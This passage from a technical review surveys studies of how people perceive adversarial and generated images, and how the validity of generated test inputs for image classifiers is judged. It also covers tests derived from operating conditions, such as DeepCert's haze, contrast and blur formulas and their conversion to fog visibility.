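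When choosing between two images altered toward the same class, people slightly preferred those made with a self-attention network, which can compare distant parts of a picture, to those made with a convolutional network. The self-attention alterations followed edges more closely, and people tended to prefer images with stronger edges, but the correlation was only 0.16.

### Guessing the machine's label

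Forced choice can also make people seem to agree with a network more than they do. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine sometimes gives pictures surprising labels and asked them to guess the labels it had given. Many of the pictures were fooling images, which are patterns built to make a network confidently detect an object that is not there. AlexNet, for example, labelled a round golden blob "bagel".

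Zhou and Firestone (2019) emphasised the share of participants who chose the same label as the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data to find how often participants agreed with the network on average.

| Pictures | Choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
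| Fooling patterns | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | 48 labels, guessing the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling patterns | 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | Eight pictures to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
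| Altered handwritten digits | Nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-drawn objects with an adversarial texture | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. Someone who guessed at random on 48 questions would match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everybody with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that this rule would count about 45% of random guessers as agreeing with it. The actual figures of 88% and 90% show that people beat chance, but none of the 335 participants matched the network on even half of the pictures.

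Much of the agreement came from a few patterns, such as one labelled "chain-link fence" that looked like a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was at or below chance. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were often using a colour or a curve to rule out the other labels, so they tested ten of the patterns with new alternatives. For example, the network labelled a pattern containing a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the new alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives but 28.5% with alternatives that looked similar, and guessing would give 25%.

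They chose the look-alikes by eye, and a determined critic could presumably find others that push agreement below chance. Still, the network gave its own label more than 99% confidence with all 1,000 labels available, including the look-alikes, while people had several reasonable answers for the same curve.

Agreement also depends on the kind of picture. The static patterns in the table contain a faint central object, visible if one looks very closely. When Dujmović and colleagues generated static by a different method and asked people which of three pictures matched a label, agreement was at chance, and no single picture did reliably better.

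Zhou and Firestone do not argue that people recognise the blob as a bagel. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as though it *is* a dog, and a classifier that must choose from a fixed list cannot express the difference. They also doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in Goodfellow and colleagues' famous panda. In many pictures of that kind, the change is too small to alter any pixel on a monitor, so people may be immune because of the limits of the eye or the screen rather than because of how they classify objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that other attacks change a picture's colours or an object's pose, which people see clearly and ignore.

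### Alterations made with robust networks

Alterations made with adversarially trained networks have a much larger effect on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds and offered nine answers, such as dog, bird, fish and insect. They limited the alteration to a total distance of 30, or about 20 brightness steps per value when spread over each picture's 150,528 values. Two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 does not stop people from recognising objects.

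The most effective network was trained against attacks of distance 3. When it altered images by distance 30, about 90% of people's answers were no longer the original class. When the attack aimed for a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Alterations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, up to the same distance, did not work either.

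The disruption was much the same for exposures from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so viewing time does not explain this result. The starting picture also made little difference. Targeting a class succeeded 55% of the time when starting from miscellaneous internet photographs and 70% when starting from pure noise.

These experiments do not show that people are as fragile as networks. Elsayed and colleagues could call an answer wrong because they assumed that their alterations were too small to change what the picture showed. If most people call an altered dog a bird, that assumption is doubtful, and a network that also answers "bird" has not clearly made a mistake. Gaziv and colleagues' alterations were also about ten times as large as the two-step limit of Veerabadran and colleagues would allow on a picture of this size. Gaziv and colleagues do show that robust networks respond to many of the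 same changes as people. The match is incomplete, because people needed about twice as large a change as a second robust network did for the same disruption. More robustness also did not always bring a closer match. Alterations made using a network trained against distance 10 disrupted people less than those made using a network trained against distance 3.

### Metamers

Metamers are the reverse of adversarial examples: a network treats two inputs as equivalent, but people may not. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them as follows:

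1. Give a network a natural picture and record the activity at one of its stages.
2. Start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the noise produces almost the same activity at that stage.
3. Check that the match is far closer than between two random pictures, and that the network gives both inputs the same class.
4. Show people the result and ask which of 16 classes it belongs to.

A one-way network cannot recover a difference lost at an earlier stage, so every stage after the matched one treats the two inputs alike. If the network discards only what people also ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to recognise the metamer.

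People recognised metamers from the early stages of ten standard vision networks, but their accuracy fell to nearly chance by the last stages. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise. The results were similar for networks trained without labels and for speech networks, where people had to pick the spoken word from a list of 793. Training on repainted pictures, which Geirhos and colleagues had used to make networks rely less on texture and more on shape, did not make the metamers easier to recognise.

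Every version of adversarial training that Feather and colleagues tried on vision networks made the metamers more recognisable to people, whereas training on random noise of the same size did not. People still recognised metamers from late layers less well than natural pictures. A network's robustness was a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers were. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between the two was 0.73, but most of that came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Within a separate group of 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet one produced much more recognisable metamers than the other. Adversarial training therefore seems to help through something besides the robustness it produces.

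Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise metamers made from an ordinary network's late layers. The metamers that people recognised best were also the ones that other networks recognised best. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from peculiarities of the individual network, which people and other networks don't share, and adversarial training seems to remove some of them. Failing this test is more informative than passing it, since a program that merely copied its input would pass perfectly without seeing as people do.

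### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

Another way to compare networks with people is to show people controversial stimuli, which are pictures that two networks classify differently, and see which network they agree with. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, recount that when Golan and colleagues did this in 2020 with digits and CIFAR-10, people tended to agree with robust networks over ordinary ones. Pictures that two robust networks classified differently were often unrecognisable, so people had little to judge.

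Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by searching only among pictures that the image generator BigGAN could draw. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and eight classes:

1. Choose two classifiers and give each a different target, such as "lion" for the first and "garbage truck" for the second.
2. Describe a picture by 130 numbers, of which 128 control its appearance and two control the mix of the target classes.
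3. Search for numbers that minimise −log p₁(lion) − log p₂(garbage truck), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two classifiers give. The total is near zero only if both are confident in their own targets.
4. Repeat the search from at least eight random starting points and keep the three pictures on which the less confident classifier is most confident.

Four classifiers form six pairs, and eight classes give 56 ways to assign two different targets, so there were 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures. Sixty participants each judged 168 of them, with no time limit, which gave ten judgments per picture. They chose between the two target classes and said whether they were guessing, hesitating or certain.

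| What predicts a participant's answer | Pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Those made to divide it from another classifier | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Same | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | Same | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | Same | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | Same | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Those made to divide two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
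| Another participant | All 1,008 | 81.3% |

Ambiguous pictures don't explain the scores near 50%. Even when all ten participants gave the same answer, the four classifiers matched it only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When participants said they were certain, the classifiers matched their answers 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority answer among the other participants matched at least 92.6% of the time. Taking confidence into account revealed a weak correspondence between people and two of the classifiers, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, but no statistically significant correspondence for the other two.

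### What the chance scores mean

The two classifiers targeted by a picture always give opposite answers, so every human answer matches exactly one of them. This design forces the average over all four classifiers to be about 50%, and the four scores in the table average 50.0%.

Individual scores could have been very different. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who followed one classifier's preferences, with enough randomness to make them as consistent with one another as the real participants were. That classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, depending on which of the four it was, and the other three would have had to average below 50%. A classifier with human preferences would therefore have stood out, but none did, since people sided with each classifier in the six pairs between 42.1% and 57.9% of the time.

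The scores are weaker evidence of how often the classifiers depart from people. If four classifiers agreed with people almost everywhere but each had a few odd regions of its own, a search for disagreement would lead straight to those regions. People would side with each classifier about half the time, and the scores would again be near 50%. The experiment shows that each classifier has regions where it confidently contradicts people and that a search can find them fairly easily, but it does not measure how large those regions are.

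The 17 additional classifiers give better evidence of a general gap between classifiers and people, because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make or select any pictures and excluded classifiers closely related to the original four. The additional classifiers' agreement with individual participants ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%. The average was 14 percentage points below the agreement between participants, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0. Classifiers that were more accurate under attack were not reliably closer to people.

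This comparison still favours people somewhat, because the search selected pictures that made robust classifiers disagree. The 17 classifiers had much in common with the four used in the search, and any two of the 17 agreed only 67.2% of the time. Nobody had selected the pictures to make people disagree, and nobody knows how to run such a search on a person's brain. People may have individual blind spots that one would reveal.

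The generated pictures also limit what the result shows about ordinary scenes. They all contain something like an object, but some forms are hard to describe, and a participant who saw neither a lion nor a garbage truck still had to choose one. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the four classifiers pick the right class out of 1,000 between 71% and 80% of the time. The 67.3% does not mean that a robust classifier misreads a third of ordinary photographs. The pictures help locate a classifier's boundaries, but to use the result as a test, an engineer would have to find out how often real scenes fall in the regions where people and classifiers disagree.

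### How the results fit together

Ambiguous pictures can also show where the boundary between two classes falls. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, generated 300 pictures ranging from mostly duck to mostly rabbit. They did so by mixing the numerical codes that an image generator uses for "a duck" and "a rabbit", with a proportion α of rabbit. They then fitted a curve to the answers:

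P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α − b)))

Here b is the mixture at which the two answers are equally likely, and β measures how sharply the answers change around it. Suppose β is 20 for both a person and a classifier, but b is 0.5 for the person and 0.4 for the classifier. At α = 0.45, the person answers "rabbit" 27% of the time and the classifier 73%.

Hu and colleagues found a difference in this direction. People's boundary was closer to the halfway mixture, while eight pretrained classifiers generally switched to "rabbit" earlier, and most switched more sharply. In a second series, from elephant to rabbit, people's boundary was again closer to halfway, though the classifiers' shifts were smaller. The halfway point is a property of the generator's codes, not the right answer, so the experiment shows that the boundaries differ but not whose is better.

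A shifted boundary can reconcile much of the other evidence. Suppose that people call a picture a bird when some score passes 2, and a robust network does so when the same score passes 1. If the picture starts as a dog with a score of 0, a large enough alteration will change both answers, but it must be twice as large to change people's, roughly as Gaziv and colleagues found. The network will call every picture with a score between 1 and 2 a bird, while people will not, and a search for disagreement will find exactly those pictures, however rare they are. Alterations made with robust networks can therefore work on people even though the two boundaries differ.

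Attacks on ordinary networks can exploit faint patterns that influence people slightly at most, as in the 52% result of Veerabadran and colleagues. That result shows that people are somewhat sensitive to such patterns, at least when they come from an attack on many networks at once. Metamers show that people and networks also differ in which differences between pictures affect their responses, as well as in where their category boundaries lie.

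Adversarial training reduces a network's dependence on faint patterns, but it constrains the network's answers only close to the training photographs. Reznik and colleagues' four classifiers were trained against changes of up to 4/255 per value, and that training did not constrain where the boundary between a lion and a garbage truck should fall among pictures farther away. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what the pictures in each class look like as well as to tell the classes apart. Classifiers of this kind predicted people's answers better on digits and CIFAR-10, but the researchers leave open whether they would on ImageNet.

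## Studies of whether generated test inputs are valid

A test generator is a program that makes new inputs for a system and reports the ones on which the system fails. A failure is evidence only if the input has a right answer and the system gave a different one. Many generators check neither condition, and when researchers asked people to look at the generated images, they found that a large share of the reported failures were unusable.

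### How generators work

Most generators start from a seed, an input with a known label that the system gets right, and change it until the system's answer changes. Riccio and Tonella describe three ways to make the change:

- **Changing pixels.** DeepXplore brightens or darkens a picture or covers small parts of it, and DLFuzz adds faint noise.
- **Changing a model of the scene.** DeepJanus converts a handwritten digit into a set of curves, moves one of the points that define them and draws the digit again.
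- **Searching a latent space.** The latent space is the set of number lists that a generative model such as BigGAN can turn into pictures. Sinvad alters the numbers directly, while a method called Feature Perturbations alters the model's activity as it draws.

An image classifier produces an output for any array of the right size, so it doesn't raise an error on an invalid image the way a square-root function can on a negative number. A person or a separate program therefore has to check that each generated image is valid, meaning that a person could confidently label it, and that it still has the same label as the seed image.

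### From reported failures to usable ones

Suppose that generator A reports 1,000 failures. People can label 800 of the pictures, and 600 of those still show what the seed showed, so 600 failures are usable. The 200 invalid pictures have no right answer. Another 200 are valid but have changed class, like a 5 that now looks like a 6. If the classifier answers "6", A reports a failure although the answer is correct. If it answers "8", the error is real, but someone has to relabel the picture to find that out. Generator B reports only 750 failures, but 720 are valid and 690 of those keep their label, so B produces 90 more usable failures than A.

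Such reversals also happen in practice. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same search with three kinds of generative model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress pictures and rebuild them, a generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to draw pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones, and a diffusion model turns noise into a picture step by step. The search made random changes to the latent numbers, kept the versions that most reduced the right class's lead in the classifier's scores, and recombined them until the classifier made a mistake. Two raters from a paid pool of 364 then judged each picture.

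Each cell below gives the number of reported failures, then how many were valid, then how many were valid and kept their label. Each generator started from 100 seeds and used the larger of two step sizes.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
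| Teddy bears | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| Pizzas | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

On house numbers, the diffusion model produced the most reported failures but the fewest usable ones. On pizzas, the GAN produced the most reported failures, but the diffusion model produced more usable ones. The counts of valid pictures are somewhat low because they include only pictures that both raters accepted.

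Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps make pictures less valid across all the models. But when the diffusion model generated house numbers, the smaller step produced 66 failures, 15 of them usable, while the larger step produced 95, of which only 4 were usable.

Some evaluations use no human judges. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) compares four generators by how many defects they find, how often they cause the network to misclassify, how similar the pictures look by an automatic measure, and how large the changes are. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) counts failures and measures how far each picture has drifted from its seed in a network's internal representation. A small drift suggests that a picture of a 5 still shows a 5, but it doesn't rule out that the picture now shows a 6.

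Invalid pictures can also make testing look more thorough than it was. Some developers measure neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates, and invalid pictures can raise it because they activate units too. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) found that three generators produced many invalid inputs, which inflated coverage.

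### Five generators compared

Riccio and Tonella tested the five generators described above. Each produced 100 misclassified handwritten digits and 100 misclassified house numbers from seeds showing a 5. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 misclassified ImageNet pictures from seeds showing a pizza. A total of 220 people judged the pictures, two per picture, and the researchers discarded pictures on which the two disagreed about validity.

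The first figure in each cell is the share of valid pictures, and the second is the share of those valid pictures that kept their label.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizzas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (pixels) | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz (pixels) | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad (latent space) | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations (latent space) | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
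| DeepJanus (model of the digit) | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | – |

Multiplying the two figures gives the approximate share of usable failures. On house numbers, DeepXplore ranks fourth of five by validity but first by usable failures, at about 61%. Sinvad ranks second by validity, but only about 8% of its failures are usable, because it generated convincing house numbers that were no longer 5s. The pizza results rest on few pictures. The raters agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20, so its 60% represents only six pictures.

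The generators failed in different ways. DeepXplore sometimes brightened or darkened a picture until nothing was visible. Sinvad, unlike Feature Perturbations, did not keep the generative model's internal values within the range seen in training. DeepJanus redrew colourful house numbers as black-and-white outlines, a method much better suited to handwritten digits.

DLFuzz had the best or joint-best validity on all three tasks because the noise it adds is so faint. Pictures with such noise are valid but not realistic, so a high validity rate doesn't show whether the system's sensors could record the pictures.

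### Where correct behaviour ends

Every classifier fails on some images, even if only on ones that nobody could read. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, therefore ask whether the boundary between correct and incorrect behaviour lies within the range of valid inputs. If a digit classifier misclassifies a 5 only after it has become illegible, they count that as a pass.

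Their tool, DeepJanus, searches for pairs of similar inputs on opposite sides of the boundary. For each digit, it calculates the classifier's confidence in the right class minus its highest confidence in any other class. This margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, so a pair with margins of 0.3 and −0.2 straddles the boundary. The search favours pairs whose members are close together but which differ from pairs already found, so that the pairs spread along the boundary.

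They ran it on a good classifier, with 99.1% accuracy on ordinary test digits, and a poor one, with 84.3%. They then showed 180 of the misclassified digits to 20 people, one person per digit, and asked them to identify each digit and rate their confidence from −2 to 2.

| Classifier | People named the original digit | Average confidence when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 69 of 90 | 0.46 |
| Poor | 82 of 90 | 1.52 |

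The inputs that the good classifier got wrong were also harder for people to read. But people could still read about three quarters of them, so the classifier does not pass the test as stated. DeepJanus was searching for failures, so that fraction is not an error rate.

The human assessment is also cruder than the later one. People had to name a digit from 0 to 9 even if they saw none in the picture, so the count combines validity with label preservation. Only one person judged each picture, so a careless answer looks the same as an illegible digit.

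A generator's validity rate depends partly on the classifier it attacks. A better classifier has fewer easy failures to find, so a larger share of the generator's reported failures will be illegible or will have changed class. The same generator may produce 91% readable failures for last year's classifier and 77% for this year's. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the generators attacked the same classifier.

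### Newer generators

Diffusion models produce much better pictures than older generative models, but their pictures can still change class. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, which generates a picture with a diffusion model, then adjusts a small network attached to the model until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. The method penalizes changes that move far from the first picture.

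| Generator | ImageNet pictures that fooled the classifier | Pictures that kept their label, according to people | Realism, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA (diffusion) | 100% | 79% | 0.75 |
| GIFTbench (diffusion) | 100% | 46% | 0.44 |
| Mimicry (GAN) | 82–95% | 29% | 0.39 |

Only human inspection of the pictures shows a difference between HyNeA and GIFTbench. The human ratings come from a small study with 20 raters and an agreement score of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each of the two surveys included only two GIFTbench pictures, so GIFTbench's 46% is based on four pictures. A very similar diffusion generator did much better in the study by Maryam and colleagues, where 63 of 73 pizzas and 46 of 87 teddy bears were usable. Weissl and colleagues also generated road scenes in which an object detector missed its targets. These scenes are the closest to a safety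 application, but the study asked people only about the ImageNet pictures.

A developer can raise validity by keeping pictures closer to the typical, at a price. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, moved each latent list w toward the average list w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1 nothing changes, and a smaller ψ gives more typical pictures. Lowering ψ from 1 to 0.6 raised the number of handwritten digits that people accepted as valid from 11 of 25 to 20 of 25, but the average perceptual difference between the accepted digits fell from 0.194 to 0.152. For CIFAR-10, the number accepted rose from 13 to 17 of 25, and the difference fell from 0.424 to 0.383. The samples are small, and validity did not rise steadily as ψ fell, since ψ = 0.5 gave fewer valid pictures than 0.6 in both cases. Testers who want unusual but valid inputs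 have reason to be wary of this method, because it removes the unusual ones first.

### Automated validators

Asking people to judge every image is slow, so researchers have built programs to check validity. Riccio and Tonella tested two, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train a variational autoencoder (VAE) on the classifier's training images and reject any new image that the VAE reconstructs poorly. SelfOracle sets its cut-off so that it would reject only 0.01% of ordinary images, while DAIV chooses the cut-off that best separates the training images from a second, unrelated collection.

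The validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average across generators and tasks, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. I think that is too generous, because most of the pictures were valid and a rule that accepted everything would have scored about 88% by the same calculation. Of the 95 pictures that people judged invalid, DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle rejected 29. All 29 were house numbers from DeepJanus, and SelfOracle rejected nearly every picture in that group, including 46 that people could read.

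Of the handwritten digits generated by DeepXplore, DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 valid ones and accepted all 18 invalid ones. Real MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, and slight noise there is enough for DAIV to reject a readable digit. On ImageNet, by contrast, both validators accepted every picture, even incoherent patchworks that people rejected, because the VAE had learned so many fine details that it could rebuild almost anything.

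A VAE validator measures how closely an image resembles the collected data, which is a serious weakness for a road-sign system because the scenes missing from those data are often the ones a tester most needs. Suppose the validator rejects photographs with a mean squared reconstruction error above 0.020, and an ordinary photograph of a stop sign scores 0.010. Adversarial noise of 8/255 on every value adds about 0.0314², or 0.001, if the VAE rebuilds the same picture as before. The noisy photograph scores 0.011 and passes, although no camera would produce it. A photograph of a sign half covered in wet snow may score 0.030 because the training set has few such signs, and the validator rejects it even though the operational design domain (ODD) includes snow.

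Newer validators again use human judgement. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) compares each altered picture with its original on 13 measures and trains a simple classifier to judge validity from them. A person decides the uncertain cases, and those answers are used to improve the classifier. The method reached 97% accuracy on average and clearly outperformed two methods that used a single measure with the same amount of human labelling. But it needs an original for comparison, so it does not suit pictures generated from scratch.

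*DeepNaqqal* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes a validator, aligned with human judgement, that predicts whether an input is valid. According to *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026), the validator does not address whether the expected answer has changed.

Duan and colleagues try to check both. They test vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. A small edit to the picture or the question can change the right answer, so a second vision-language model acts as judge. It sees the original input and its answer, and decides whether the altered input keeps that answer before it sees the tested model's response. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the reported failures, and people agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of its confirmations, depending on the task. Out of 1,000 reported failures, about 725 to 773 would therefore be both confirmed and genuine. The judge is accurate enough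 to save a lot of labour, but agreement on the confirmed failures does not measure how many genuine ones it rejected, and it could make the same mistakes as the model under test.

### When people are not the right judges

Human recognition is a sensible criterion for handwritten digits because people decide what counts as a 5, but it works less well for steering. In a second experiment with DeepJanus, a simulated car had to stay in its lane. Riccio and Tonella checked the roads against an American highway design guideline, which recommends a bend radius of at least 47 feet at 15 mph. Of the 142 roads on which the better system left its lane, only 1 met the guideline, compared with 56 of 229 for the poorer system.

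A rule like this is easy to apply, gives consistent results, and needs no raters. But it describes how engineers should build roads, and some existing roads have tighter bends than it allows. If a car will drive on those roads, rejecting tests with such bends as invalid would discard real failures.

Expert judgement can also treat two different problems as one. Ghobari and colleagues worked with a company that looks for faults in photographs of power-grid equipment. To prepare for Canadian winters, the company adds artificial snow to pictures from South Korea. The researchers count a picture as invalid if the snowflakes make no sense, or if the snow hides so much that even an expert could not find a fault. Nonsensical snowflakes are a defect of the generator, but a white-out can really happen. If those pictures are discarded, the company cannot use them to test whether its system reports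 a blocked view or declares the equipment sound, which it would presumably want to know.

Generated images that look real to experts may still differ from real ones in ways that affect a network. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) reports that 11 specialists tried to tell real microscope images of microtubules, which are tiny filaments inside cells, from images generated by a diffusion model. They were right in 56 of 110 trials, about as often as if they had guessed. This is strong evidence that the images look real to people. But networks can rely on patterns that people don't see, as the retraining experiments showed, and a generator may get those patterns wrong. A network could then fail on a generated image because of a trace left by the generator that no microscope would produce.

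For some sensors, a person cannot supply the right answer. A thermal camera can record a pedestrian on a road too dark for anyone to see one, and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, produces lists of distances that are hard to read by eye. Rejecting these inputs because a person cannot label them would remove the cases for which engineers installed the sensor. The engineers could place a dummy at a measured position, so that they know the right answer without a rater, and compare generated data with recordings from the same sensor. They could also reject anything physically impossible, such as a direct laser reflection from behind a solid wall.

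## Methods that derive tests from the operating conditions

A tester can instead start with a condition that the operational design domain (ODD) allows, such as fog, and then produce pictures of it. A measurement, rather than a rater's impression, can then determine whether a picture belongs in the test set.

### From a word to a number

Turning the word "fog" into a check on an input takes four steps:

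1. Choose a quantity that someone can measure, such as the meteorological optical range in metres.
2. State its limit in the ODD.
3. Choose a formula that adds fog to a picture, with a setting for how much.
4. Convert that setting into the measured quantity, and reject any picture beyond the limit.

*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), written by engineers from French rail, aerospace and car-parts companies, covers the first step. Under its guidelines, developers identify every variable that characterises the domain and trace their training and test data back to it. For pictures, the variables include brightness, weather, viewing angle, distance, partial blocking of the object, the number of pixels it occupies and the camera's settings. The fourth step is the easiest to skip, but without it nobody can tell whether a failure in artificial fog falls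 inside the domain.

### Haze, contrast and blur in DeepCert

DeepCert is a tool that carries out the third step. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, describe three conditions by formulas, each with a single level h between 0 and 1. For a pixel value x, also between 0 and 1:

- **Haze:** x′ = (1 − h)·x + h·C, where C is the colour of the haze.
- **Contrast:** x′ = (x − h/2)/(1 − h), with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1.
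- **Blur:** x′ is a weighted average of the pixel and its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to h.

White haze at level 0.5 raises a black digit from 0 to 0.5 and leaves the white face of the sign at 1, which halves the contrast between them. The contrast formula at the same level turns everything below 0.25 black and everything above 0.75 white, much as a camera does when some parts of a scene are too dark for it to record and others are too bright. Blur represents poor focus, or grease and water on the lens.

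For each picture, DeepCert searches for the level at which the network starts to fail. It tries 0.5 first, then 0.25 if the network failed or 0.75 if it didn't, and keeps halving the interval until it is narrower than 0.002.

Paterson and colleagues applied this to six networks that classify seven German speed-limit signs. The two best, both convolutional, classified 98.8% and 98.4% of unaltered signs correctly. The first was also more accurate at most haze levels, but the second was more accurate at levels above about 0.7 and more robust to changes in contrast. Of the four simpler networks, the most accurate on clear pictures was less accurate than the others in even a little haze. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks classified about 85% of unaltered pictures correctly and the simpler ones about 50%, but the simpler ones were more accurate under heavy blur. A developer who chose by accuracy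 on clear pictures could therefore pick the wrong network for a foggy region.

One kind of speed sign hardly lost accuracy at any level of haze. At level 1, haze turns every picture into a plain rectangle, and both convolutional networks classified that rectangle as this sign. The sign's steady accuracy there reflects the networks' default answer to a blank image rather than robustness. Strong contrast can also erase a sign. If a shaded sign has a face with brightness 0.2 and digits with brightness 0.1, both turn black at contrast level 0.5, and the picture is no longer valid. DeepCert's search continues past the point where a person could read the sign, so a tester has to add a legibility limit separately.

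### Testing and proof

A search tries only some levels, so it can miss a failure between them. Paterson and colleagues therefore also used Marabou, a program that determines whether a set of equations and inequalities describing a network has a solution. They used it to check whether any haze level from 0 to some limit p makes a wrong class score at least as high as the right one. If there is no solution, this proves that the network classifies that picture correctly at every level up to p. Haze suits this method because each pixel value changes linearly with the haze level h, unlike in the contrast and blur formulas.

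They verified only haze, and only on the smallest networks, which correctly classified 82% and 85% of the speed signs. For each of 30 pictures of one sign, the proof and the search gave the same haze level.

For one CIFAR-10 picture of a truck, the search reported a first failure at level 0.365, but Marabou found one at 0.0723. The network classified the truck as a car at that level and at 0.15, then classified it correctly at 0.18. A search that starts with 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375 and then closes in never tests a level below 0.25. Testing levels in steps of 0.01 first would have caught this failure with little computation, though only a proof can rule out failures over ranges too narrow for those steps to hit.

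The proof is about the formula. Whether the formula describes fog is a separate question, and no verifier can answer it.

### Large for a pixel, ordinary for a person

Paterson and colleagues also computed the smallest change per pixel value that could fool the two small networks on the same signs. Three of their examples:

| Sign | Network | Smallest adversarial change per value | Lowest haze level that causes an error |
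|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0.002 | 0.623 |
| First | B | 0.006 | 0.525 |
| Second | A | 0.002 | 0.451 |
| Second | B | 0.002 | 0.225 |
| Third | A | 0.006 | 0.592 |
| Third | B | 0.006 | 0.752 |

On the first sign, network B withstands a larger adversarial change but less haze. On the other two signs, the networks have equal adversarial limits but very different haze limits. Robustness to adversarial pixel changes is evidently a poor guide to robustness in haze, at least for these small networks.

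Haze at level 0.5 moves a black pixel by 0.5, about 16 times the usual limit of 8/255 on an attacker's change. A proof that a network withstands every change up to 8/255 therefore covers almost no weather. People can still read digits through this haze because it shrinks every difference in brightness by the same factor and leaves every edge where it was, so the digits look fainter but keep their shape. Haze of a given colour can change a picture in only one pattern, while an attacker can pick the worst of an enormous number of tiny changes, so a network that reads signs well in fog may still fail under invisible noise.

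### How thick is the fog?

DeepCert's haze level is, in the words of Paterson and colleagues, "a proxy for the density of the haze", with no unit attached. The formula does have the same form as the standard optics of fog, in which the air removes a fixed fraction of an object's light per metre and adds scattered light of its own. The factor 1 − h is then the share of the sign's light that reaches the camera. Since the meteorological optical range V is the distance over which 5% of a beam survives, a sign at distance d sends through a share of 0.05^(d/V), which gives

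V = d × ln 0.05 / ln(1 − h)

If level 0.5 means that half the light from a sign 80 metres away is lost, V is 80 × 2.996/0.693, or about 346 metres. An older convention defines visibility as the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the sky falls to 2%, which gives about 450 metres for the same fog. An ODD that gives a limit in metres has to specify which definition it uses.

Suppose, as in the earlier stop-sign example, that the ODD admits fog down to an optical range of 200 metres. The highest haze level that is still in-domain depends on how far away the sign is:

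| Distance to the sign | Highest in-domain haze level |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.26 |
| 40 m | 0.45 |
| 80 m | 0.70 |
| 120 m | 0.83 |

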